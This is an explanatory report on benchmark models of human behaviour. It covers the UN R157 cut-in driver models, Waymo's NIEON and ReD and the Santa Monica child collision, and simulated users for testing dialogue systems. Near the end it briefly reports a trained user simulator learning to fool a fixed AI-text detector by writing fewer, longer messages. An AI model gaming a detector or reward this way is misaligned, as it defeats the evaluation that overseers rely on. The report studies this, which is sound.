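Mattas and colleagues tested both models, along with the binding cut-in rule and a model from the company Mobileye, on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They selected the most hazardous cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. Nobody crashed in highD, so a good model should class all of these cut-ins as preventable. A model that braked for everything could pass that test, so they also selected pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where no reaction was necessary.

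Mattas and colleagues show three recordings in which the driver began to slow down gently a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. Their simulations suggest that this anticipation matters most when the other car is far ahead and moving sideways slowly. They concluded that the Fuzzy Safety Model was the most suitable of the four models, and it went into the proposal for amending the regulation.

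The evidence for that choice is limited. Mattas and colleagues evaluated their own model, and they acknowledge that the sample was small. Recordings without crashes can show that a model is too slow, but not that it avoids collisions no human could avoid. Mattas and colleagues also found that the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

They also did not test exactly the models now in the regulation. They programmed the reaction-time model to perceive a cut-in after 0.72 m of sideways movement, rather than after 0.4 seconds. These thresholds match only if the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At half that speed, their version takes 0.8 seconds to perceive the cut-in, which puts it at a disadvantage. They also set the Fuzzy Safety Model's comfortable braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4, which makes it respond earlier.

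### Tests in 38 near-crashes

The models are supposed to determine what a driver could have done in an emergency, so near-crashes are a more relevant test than ordinary traffic. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) used near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. Bärgman had already used SHRP2 to replay crashes.

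A search of the database returned 685 cut-in events, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data and kept 51. It dropped events in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted, or was crawling in a traffic jam, and events on curved roads or with little real danger. Olleja and colleagues dropped 11 more because the video didn't show the other car clearly enough and two because they couldn't tell when the driver began to react, which left 38.

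The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video, then removed the driver's reaction. From the moment the driver's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², they held the driver's car at a constant speed until a model started braking. A model could also start braking earlier than the driver had. The other car kept to its recorded path. When there was no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

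| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The reaction-time model crashed in three events that a real driver had escaped. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. A person would notice that speed, but the model still waits for the car to leave the wandering zone and then takes its fixed 1.15 seconds to react. The typical delay of half a second is large for a motorway emergency. In the example with the 20 m gap, braking half a second sooner would avoid the crash with 4 m to spare.

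Three of the 24 events that needed a reaction ended in a crash. That is 13%, but with so few events the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 31%. There is stronger evidence that the model brakes late, since it braked after the driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked.

The Fuzzy Safety Model didn't crash, but in five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the driver did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reaction-time model is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful. They suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car's sideways movement will bring it into their path.

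### The drivers missing from the sample

Every driver in the sample avoided a crash, which favours the humans in the comparison. Some cut-ins leave enough time only for a quick driver to react, and the sample leaves out the slower drivers who crashed. Even a perfect model of the average driver might therefore crash in a few of the replays. This selection probably doesn't explain much of the half-second delay, though. If attentive drivers often crashed in cut-ins like these, the 685 events found in the search should include more than three crashes.

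The sample also leaves out people who steered, because neither model can steer. It therefore can't show how often a careful driver would have avoided a collision by changing lanes when braking alone was not enough. Both models could class such a collision as unpreventable.

The sample also probably leaves out many of the drivers whom the Fuzzy Safety Model is meant to represent, those who see a cut-in coming and ease off early. SHRP2 researchers found near-crashes by looking for signs such as hard braking, which these drivers would often not have shown. The drivers in the sample had reacted late enough to end up in a near-crash, and two-thirds of them were under 35. The model might look less extreme compared with the most careful drivers, although it would still be hard to explain why it brakes for a car two lanes away.

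In a master's thesis, *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, Solin (2025) tested the models by replaying 48 cut-in crashes from Volvo's accident database. In 13 of them, the other car was completely ahead when it began to cut in, and the following car ran into it front first. The reaction-time model avoided five of these 13. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided nine of 11, excluding two in which it braked well before the cut-in began. Neither model avoided any of the other 35 crashes, mainly because both respond only to a car that is ahead of them.

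So the reaction-time model sometimes avoids a crash that a real driver did not. But this sample favours the models, because they could only equal the drivers or do better, and some of the drivers may not have been paying attention. The wide difference between the models is a more useful finding. Even with samples this small, the choice of model evidently determines whether many ordinary rear-end crashes after a cut-in count as preventable.

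### Does a legal yardstick have to resemble real drivers?

A benchmark driver can be *descriptive* or *normative*. The first kind describes how people drive, so evidence about people can show that it is wrong. The second sets a level that automated cars must reach, and lawmakers can choose that level whether or not human drivers reach it. The binding cut-in rule is normative. It allows an automated system 0.35 seconds to react, without assuming that a human could react that fast.

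Mattas and colleagues lean towards the normative view. They say models don't need to reproduce how a driver reacts, as long as they correctly classify collisions as preventable or unpreventable. They point out that a single fixed model of a careful driver can't be perfect, because people drive differently under different conditions. With a fixed rule, though, manufacturers know what to design for and authorities can check whether they have done it.

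But sorting collisions correctly still depends on facts about people. Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if "a competent and careful human driver" could prevent it, so a model that sorts collisions differently is wrong by the regulation's own standard. Olleja and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that a benchmark driver should not crash where a competent and careful person would not. The reaction-time model fails this requirement because, used alone, it would class as unpreventable three collisions that a person had prevented. Calling the model normative doesn't fix this, because the standard it sets is then lower than the regulation's.

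The Fuzzy Safety Model is easier to defend as a standard for automated cars than as a description of human drivers. If it avoids collisions that careful people could not, automated cars have to meet a higher standard than human drivers do, and a legislator might well want that. Under the annex, automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that humans can't.

Olleja and colleagues object that the demand could be unreasonable. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and swerves across a second or two later. The Fuzzy Safety Model may avoid a collision only because it had already slowed down for the drift, which a sensible driver would have ignored. An automated car that drives sensibly would then fail. If manufacturers responded by copying the model's early braking, their cars could annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind. The regulation doesn't require early braking,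 only that the car avoid the collision, which it may do by reacting faster or braking harder. The risk is greatest in cut-ins where only early braking would avoid a collision.

Passing a normative benchmark also shows only that a car meets the legal standard. A developer needs a model that drives like a person to claim that the car is safer than a careful person, or that a person would have hit someone harder, as Waymo claimed after the collision in Santa Monica.

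### Later amendments

The Fuzzy Safety Model entered the regulation with the amendments that raised the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. Those amendments are listed first in *UN R157* (2022), a record kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The changes it lists up to 2025 cover topics such as lane changes by heavy vehicles, electromagnetic interference and data recording, and the driver models don't appear in its summaries.

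The same is true of the latest changes. In September 2026, a UN working party backed amendments on safety management and on cars that operate in several countries, with a vote due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Another 2026 proposal may matter more for the models. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving, so manufacturers using that route would not be subject to the annex with the two model drivers.

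## Waymo's reference driver and the child struck in Santa Monica

Waymo developed its own model of a human driver, which it uses as a benchmark to decide whether new software is ready for the road. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo used a model driver to argue that a person would have hit the child harder. The strength of that argument depends on how fast the car was going before the child appeared, and the model doesn't evaluate that speed.

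### The collision

It was about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, and the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. According to the NTSB, it turned left and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went round the front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

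The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its own investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also describes the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked. The NTSB, which later drew on footage from a school camera and the Waymo car's cameras, places the SUV in the queue instead.

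Waymo used what it called "our peer-reviewed model" to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It didn't name the model or give the simulated driver's reaction time, but the model was probably NIEON, the benchmark driver that Waymo had used for several years. The difference between 6 mph and 14 mph would matter to a child, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

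### How NIEON responds to danger

NIEON stands for a driver who is Non-Impaired and has their Eyes ON the conflict. A *conflict* here is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone acts. The model first predicts when the driver would respond, then what the driver would do.

The timing of the reference driver's response depends on surprise. An analyst states what the driver expects at first (for example, that the vehicle ahead will keep moving) and what the driver has to realise (that it is braking hard). The analyst then marks when the evidence against the first belief begins and when it is complete. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, converts the time between those two points into a response time. The driver therefore responds faster to a threat that develops quickly than to one that develops slowly, whereas Regulation 157's reaction-time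 model uses a fixed delay.

The evasive manoeuvre also comes from human data. NIEON's braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. The simulation tries braking in a straight line, while swerving left, and while swerving right. It discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object, then keeps the manoeuvre with the best outcome. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this favours the model, because a person has to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

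Kusano and his co-authors, all at Waymo, write that before the company runs cars without a human driver in a new area, its software has to match or beat NIEON in simulated emergencies that other road users cause. It has to do so within each group of similar scenarios, but not in every individual scenario.

### Replaying fatal crashes from Arizona

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's system with NIEON on real fatal crashes. These researchers also work at Waymo, which first released the study in 2022. They requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work or why, reconstructed 91 of them.

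In 39 cases, the simulated Waymo car took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action. In three of these, another vehicle hit it from behind in a crash it could not have prevented. In 20 more, it avoided the crash without hard braking or steering, for instance by slowing down early. The remaining 16 needed an emergency response, so the researchers replayed them with NIEON making that response instead.

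| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, all 16 conflicts | 12 | 10 |
| With pedestrians, with cyclists, or head-on (7) | 7 | 7 |
| At intersections (9) | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions avoided is two crashes. The injury figures are more persuasive, because Waymo's system produced a lower injury risk in all six of the crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. It did so mostly by reacting earlier, and in three of the six NIEON hadn't begun to act when the vehicles collided. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path. In the pedestrian cases the two performed equally well, so the study gives no direct evidence that Waymo's system does better than an attentive driver when a child runs into the road.

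The study also doesn't test NIEON against people. It assumes that NIEON brakes as an attentive person would, and compares the automated car with NIEON. Both columns of the table are simulated, and the drivers in the original crashes are a poor comparison because many were impaired.

NIEON also takes over the car at whatever speed and position Waymo's system has chosen. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the emergency response, and they state that the comparison measures only that. In one fatal Arizona crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the simulated Waymo car drove at the limit. NIEON inherited the higher speed and didn't brake in time, so a driver model meant to be ideal had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver.

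NIEON leaves out how a driver behaves before an emergency, which is a large part of driving. Waymo's simulated car avoided 20 crashes by how it drove before any emergency arose and 12 by how it responded to one.

### What a slower approach would have changed

In Santa Monica, the model driver would have started at the Waymo car's speed of 17 mph. Waymo hasn't published the calculation behind the 14 mph figure, but a simple physics estimate gives an idea of what it implies. The estimate assumes that the car and the model driver both reach full braking instantly and slow at a constant 8 m/s², that the point of contact is fixed, and that the car was moving at exactly 6 mph at contact.

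Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph then takes 3.16 m, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.16 m. The human must have started braking 2 m closer to the child, and at 17 mph a car covers 2 m in 0.26 seconds. As a formula, the extra delay is

Δt = (v₂² − v₁²) / (2av₀),

where v₀ is the approach speed, v₁ and v₂ are the car's and the human's speeds at contact, and a is the braking. In metres per second, that is (6.26² − 2.68²) / (2 × 8 × 7.60) = 0.26.

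If the same driver, with the same delay, approached more slowly, at 12 mph, the car would travel 1.41 m before braking and have 1.75 m left. It would need 1.80 m to stop, so it would hit the child at about 2 mph. Below about 11.9 mph, it would stop in time.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Attentive human, 0.26 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits at 11 mph |
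| 13 mph | stops | hits at 6 mph |
| 11.5 mph | stops | stops |

A person who had slowed to 13 mph would have done about as well as Waymo's car did, despite reacting more slowly. Waymo's car would have stopped about 35 cm short of the child if it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

The 11.9 mph threshold doesn't depend on the braking rate of 8 m/s². If both drivers braked harder, the delay implied by Waymo's figures and the distance available would both shrink, and the two changes would cancel out. The delay is calculated as if braking were instant, but NIEON's braking builds up gradually, which has about the same effect as waiting 0.14 seconds. Part of the 0.26-second delay may therefore reflect slower braking rather than slower reactions.

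Fixing the point of contact probably understates the benefit of a slower approach. The girl came from the car's left, and the car struck her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. A car that reached her a moment later might have missed her. But the table assumes that the slower car is just as far away when she appears, whereas a car driving more slowly down the street would have been somewhere else.

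The 14 mph figure also depends on the driver's reaction time, for which NIEON uses a single estimate. Under the same assumptions, a driver who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than the model would have hit the girl at about 11.6 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. Anyone who started braking more than 0.42 seconds after Waymo's car would have hit her at the full 17 mph. Attentive people's reaction times differ by more than this, so a range would have been more informative than one number.

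### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that Waymo should compare its car with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. He says NIEON doesn't account for whether the car should have been more cautious before the child came into view. He writes that a child emerging from between vehicles is an ordinary event at school dropoff. He considers models like NIEON useful, but thinks they can't by themselves settle whether a car drove negligently.

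He made the related point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones, despite slower reflexes. A careful driver might also have taken a different route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, called on Waymo to share its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. Footage could show how much of the school traffic was visible as the car approached, and whether there was any earlier sign of the girl. Both bear on what speed was reasonable, but a model that begins with her sudden appearance leaves them out.

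Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had already defended the benchmark. They argue that people reasonably expect a driver to be attentive and unimpaired, and that NIEON is a demanding standard because every real driver sometimes looks away from the road. Waymo also uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready, and these can assess caution before a conflict. Giving both drivers the same starting speed also helps, because any difference in the outcome must then come from the emergency response.

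That is a good defence of NIEON as an engineering tool, but a weaker one of the overall safety benefit that Waymo claimed in public. Going by what Waymo's own researchers say, such a comparison can support only the narrower claim that the system brakes sooner than an attentive person who has arrived at the same place at the same speed. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't cover whether the system drives past a school as carefully as a good driver would.

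Koopman's answer to that question also needs evidence. He assumes that a careful driver would have slowed down, and the calculation shows that slowing by a few miles per hour would have canceled the car's advantage, but neither establishes how fast careful people drive there. Someone could find out fairly easily by measuring drivers' speeds past the same queue at drop-off time. The average would show what people usually do, although a court or regulator might still expect more caution.

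### ReD, the model that followed

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a benchmark called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Waymo describes it as a careful and competent human driver, and says it can represent how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict at all. If so, it could fill the gap Koopman identified.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. A driver prefers, for instance, to stay in lane, keep up speed and avoid collisions.

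ReD repeats a cycle several times a second. It estimates the other vehicle's position and motion from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow, but cannot detect growth below a certain rate. It then generates many paths the vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle starts to break them. Next, it scores its current plan against its preferences. A plan that is likely to end in a collision scores badly, and the bad scores add up. Once the total passes a threshold, ReD compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest *expected free energy*, a measure that is lower when the expected outcome fits ReD's preferences better and when the plan would yield more information. If the new plan also scores badly, the total builds up again and ReD picks another. NIEON, by contrast, commits to one manoeuvre and needs an analyst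 to mark when the surprise begins and ends.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared the model with people in two kinds of emergency. The final version has three:

- **A vehicle ahead brakes hard.** The human data came from a review of earlier studies of response times and from recordings of everyday driving. ReD reproduced the tendency to respond sooner when the gap is short and to brake harder when the danger is more urgent.
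- **An oncoming vehicle swerves into the driver's lane.** The data came from a driving simulator experiment in Leeds, which Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, designed to study how people choose an escape. There were 21 or 22 human responses for each of three angles of approach. At the middle angle, which left no obvious way out, most people crashed. So did ReD, in 82% of runs.
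- **A vehicle turns right into the driver's path at an intersection.** A Canadian simulator study supplied 26 first responses for each of two versions. ReD's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

The intersection is the strongest test, because the researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations and then left its settings unchanged for the third. ReD crashed in roughly the situations where people did, which is good evidence that it describes human drivers rather than ideal ones. This makes Waymo's label a little awkward, because a car that crashed in four out of five of the middle-angle encounters would match ReD. Whether that is good enough for a careful and competent driver is a normative question, like the one Regulation 157 raises.

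None of the three situations includes a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs further work to represent how drivers notice movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and better ways to reason about road users hidden behind other objects. Both limitations apply to the girl in Santa Monica, who entered the street from behind another object. ReD builds on an earlier model of how drivers handle blocked views, so the approach may well extend to such cases. But all the human data here concern responses to another vehicle's dangerous move, so they don't test Waymo's claim about anticipating risks.

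Even the good match at the intersection would not be close enough to support a claim like the one about Santa Monica. If a model's reaction time were off by 0.2 seconds, the human's contact speed in the simple calculation above could be anywhere from about 9 mph to the full 17 mph. ReD's reaction times also vary less than people's, because every run represents the same driver. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the model on pedestrians.

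### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo also has evidence that doesn't rely on a simulated driver. According to *Fortune* (November 2026), its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Crash rates reflect everything a car does, including how fast it passes a school, and this comparison uses real drivers. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a group of Waymo researchers call rigorous studies of this kind a key part of establishing whether automated cars are safe.

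This is much stronger evidence for Waymo's general safety than the 14 mph figure. It depends on choosing the right human drivers for comparison, since crash rates differ between roads and people don't report every minor crash. Waymo also did the analysis itself. But an 82% difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold despite a fair amount of error.

An average can still hide a weakness in particular places. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, one of them outside a school at drop-off time. With an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars would have had 18. If two of those were outside schools at drop-off time, the cars would be twice as dangerous as human drivers there, despite the overall reduction. Crash rates for school streets alone would show better how the cars compare there, but such crashes are so rare that even 270 million miles may contain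 too few for a reliable comparison.

### The investigations

Neither federal agency investigating the collision has published a conclusion. The NTSB's account of March 3, 2026 is preliminary. The agency has yet to determine the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA opened its inquiry on January 28 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school with children present, including whether it obeyed the speed limits, which is essentially Koopman's question. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 9, mentions the inquiry but reports no outcome.

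The same report covers a newer investigation into whether Waymo fixed a fault that let its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025, but according to NHTSA most of the incidents happened after that. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. A comparison with NIEON would miss most failures like these, because when a car passes a stopped bus, there is nothing for the model to respond to unless a child steps out.

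## User simulators for dialogue systems, from scripted goals to trained language models

In conversational AI, the simulated human is usually a user simulator, a program that plays the user in a conversation with the system being tested. By the early 2000s, researchers were building user simulators for spoken dialogue systems, which booked flights or recommended restaurants by voice. These systems could learn by trial and error when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer, but they needed on the order of 10,000 conversations to do so. A typical collection of recordings held about 1,000 at most, so researchers used simulated users to generate the rest.

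### The agenda-based simulator

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) designed a simulator that can work without any recorded conversations, and described it in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The simulated user has a *goal*, which lists what they want (such as a type of food) and what they need to find out (such as a phone number). They also have an *agenda*, a stack of things still to say with the most urgent on top. At the start, the simulator turns everything in the goal into something to say and puts a goodbye at the bottom. It then repeats three steps:

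1. Take one or more items off the top of the agenda and say them. The number is random but usually small.
2. Update the goal after the system replies. A question about something the user hadn't considered may add a requirement, and an answer fills in missing information.
3. Push a response to each part of the reply onto the agenda, and remove anything the user no longer needs to say.

Suppose a simulated customer wants to book an Italian restaurant in the centre for two people, and needs its name and a booking reference.

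| What the system does | Agenda before the customer speaks, top item first | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the customer | Italian; centre; two people; ask name; ask reference; goodbye | 1 |
| Mistakes "Italian" for "Indian" and asks about price | no, Italian; cheap; centre; two people; ask name; ask reference; goodbye | 1 |
| Checks that the food is Italian | yes; cheap; centre; two people; ask name; ask reference; goodbye | 4 |
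| Books a table at Rosa's | ask reference; goodbye | 1 |
| Gives the reference | goodbye | 1 |

The correction goes on top of the answer about price, so the customer clears up the misunderstanding first and returns to the price a turn later. The simulator handles meanings rather than sentences, so it doesn't represent customers who phrase things badly.

Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand and used it to train a tourist information system. The system earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one for each turn, and its average score in training levelled off at about 14 points. In a trial with 40 people, it found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), after an average of 5.59 turns, which is about 12.5 points on the same scale (0.906 × 20 − 5.59). The comparison is rough, partly because the trial stopped counting turns once the system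 had found the venue, but it suggests that the simulator was useful for training and slightly overestimated how well the system would do with people.

### Testing a system on a different simulator

In 2005, researchers usually tested a dialogue system on the same simulator they had trained it with. That year, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, examined what happens when the simulator changes. They built three simulators from 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, chose the user's reply based only on the system's last action. The Levin model added some of the normal structure of a conversation, and the Pietquin model also represented the user's goal, memory and satisfaction.

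The researchers used each simulator to train a strategy for booking flights. They awarded points for every detail the system filled in and confirmed, and subtracted one point for every system action. The strategy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 when tested on that simulator, above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system in the recordings. The same strategy scored 62.9 when tested on the Pietquin simulator. The strategy often repeated a detail back to the user without asking anything and waited for a response, which the bigram user tended to give but the Pietquin user often did not.

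The three strategies also scored about the same on the bigram simulator, even though two of them did much better on the more sophisticated simulators.

Cross-testing of this kind can't reveal a fault that all the simulators share. Each trained strategy began by asking for all four flight details at once. This would probably have overwhelmed a real caller, but none of the simulated users had trouble with it. The researchers noticed the problem by comparing the strategies with the hand-written systems, which asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time.

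### Personas and profiles

Developers now often give the language model that plays the user a *persona*, such as an impatient customer. This takes little work and requires no data about people, but models can turn a persona into a caricature. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to an instruction to be extremely distraught. Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long with the original emotional instructions as without them. The same persona can therefore produce quite different tests, depending on the model that plays it.

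Developers can also base the simulated user on a particular person. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or documents with one of nine AI assistants, then rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each user from their conversation, covering details such as message length, reactions to suggestions and the concepts they understood. GPT-4o then played the user in a new conversation and, in a separate step, rated the assistant.

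The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They compared the simulated and human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, at less than 3% of the cost of using people.

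Agreement is weaker for individual conversations than for averages, with correlations of only 0.36 and 0.33. This is partly because people's own ratings vary. Two people who used the same assistant on the same document topic gave ratings more than a point apart 42% of the time. But a safety test often has to find the few conversations that go wrong, and these results give little reason to think the simulator can do that. For documents, the simulator's ranking of the nine assistants also matched people's ranking poorly (0.37), although people had rated most of the assistants almost equally.

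For maths, describing how a person interacts helped much more than describing how they write. Describing writing style alone raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.62. But people do notice writing style. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), crowd workers who had to pick out the real user cited spelling mistakes, among other signs. A developer could therefore make a simulated user more convincing by adding typos, yet learn hardly anything more about the assistant.

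Zhu and colleagues built their profiles from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each of 7,275 users, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions, such as to leave out the full stop in one-line messages, with examples from the user's writing. The researchers then simulated 600 of the recorded conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects.

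| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7% | 39% |
| Writing style | 6% | 26% |
| Technical knowledge | 93% | 93% |
| How the user shares information | 8% | 36% |
| Pace and order of requests | 7% | 32% |
| Average | 24% | 45% |

Technical knowledge raises both averages. Excluding it, they would be about 7% and 33%, so even with a profile the simulated user usually failed to match the real one. It is hard to know how high the figure could go, because people don't write the same way every time, so even two conversations by the same person might not always match.

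Both projects also gave the simulator an advantage by using information from the test conversations. SimulatorArena's profiles came from the conversations that the simulator had to reproduce, much as Larter and colleagues fitted their simulated pedestrians to the people those pedestrians replaced. Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the test conversation, but in 150 cases the instructions still came from it.

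RealUserSim can simulate only people whose conversations have been recorded. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by compressing recorded conversations into a learned numerical representation and then generating new users from it.

### Training a model on users' turns

Chatbot developers normally train a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side. They used GPT-4o to summarise what the user wanted, without the details, in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. UserLM-8b learned to produce the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. The researchers also marked where each user had left, so the model learned when to stop.

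They compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o playing a user, and for three of the six measures they also had figures for real users.

| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words shared with the summary of the task | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Score for human writing from an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
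| Stayed in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
| Kept to the original request | 71% | 95% | – |

The researchers then had each simulated user ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant's average score was 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but no people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment shows only that UserLM-8b is harder to help. Part of that difficulty may be artificial, because UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the task information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and the assistant can hardly meet requirements it isn't told about.

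In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between staying on task and sounding natural on 2,000 tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed 64% of the task on average. GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed 80%, but it passed as human in only 10% of conversations. They trained their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, further by trial and error, rewarding it for conveying the whole task and for convincing a detector that it was human. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to fool a fixed one by writing fewer, longer messages.

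A conversation counts as usable if the simulator conveys at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and passes as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this standard 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13% on tasks with seven parts. Passing only one of three detectors is also a lenient requirement. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of only 9% of being real, down from 25% before the trial-and-error training.

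Better evidence for training on users' turns comes from a modern version of cross-testing that included people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated users. Language models scored the assistants' conversations with simulated users out of 100. In a separate study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

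| Assistant | Score with a role-playing model | Score with a model trained on users' turns | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51% |
| Trained with the model of users' turns | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score on that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The role-playing model also gave the two trained assistants almost the same score, although people preferred the second to the first 57% of the time. This is the same failure as the bigram simulator's, but confirmed with real users. The simulator trained on users' turns gave the two assistants different scores, but it also showed a 12-point improvement in the first assistant that people didn't notice. Some of that error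 may come from the models that did the scoring rather than from the simulated user.

On a benchmark built from real requests, the assistant trained with a role-playing model met 53.6% of the requirements, while the one trained with a simulator that had been trained on users' turns met 61.5%. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages raised its assistant's score to 56.6%, and giving it varied personas raised the score to 57.7%.

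### Why a better assistant need not make a better simulated user

The most capable model may not make the best simulated user, because developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and cooperative, while real users are often brief, vague and stubborn. Google Research's *ConvApparel* lists excessive wordiness, unrealistic knowledge and unreasonable patience among the faults of simulated users, and attributes their poor performance to this training.

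In one test by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who needed help would usually have no answer to give, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time. In a real evaluation, a simulated user that answers its own question could cause the assistant's failure to be recorded as a success.

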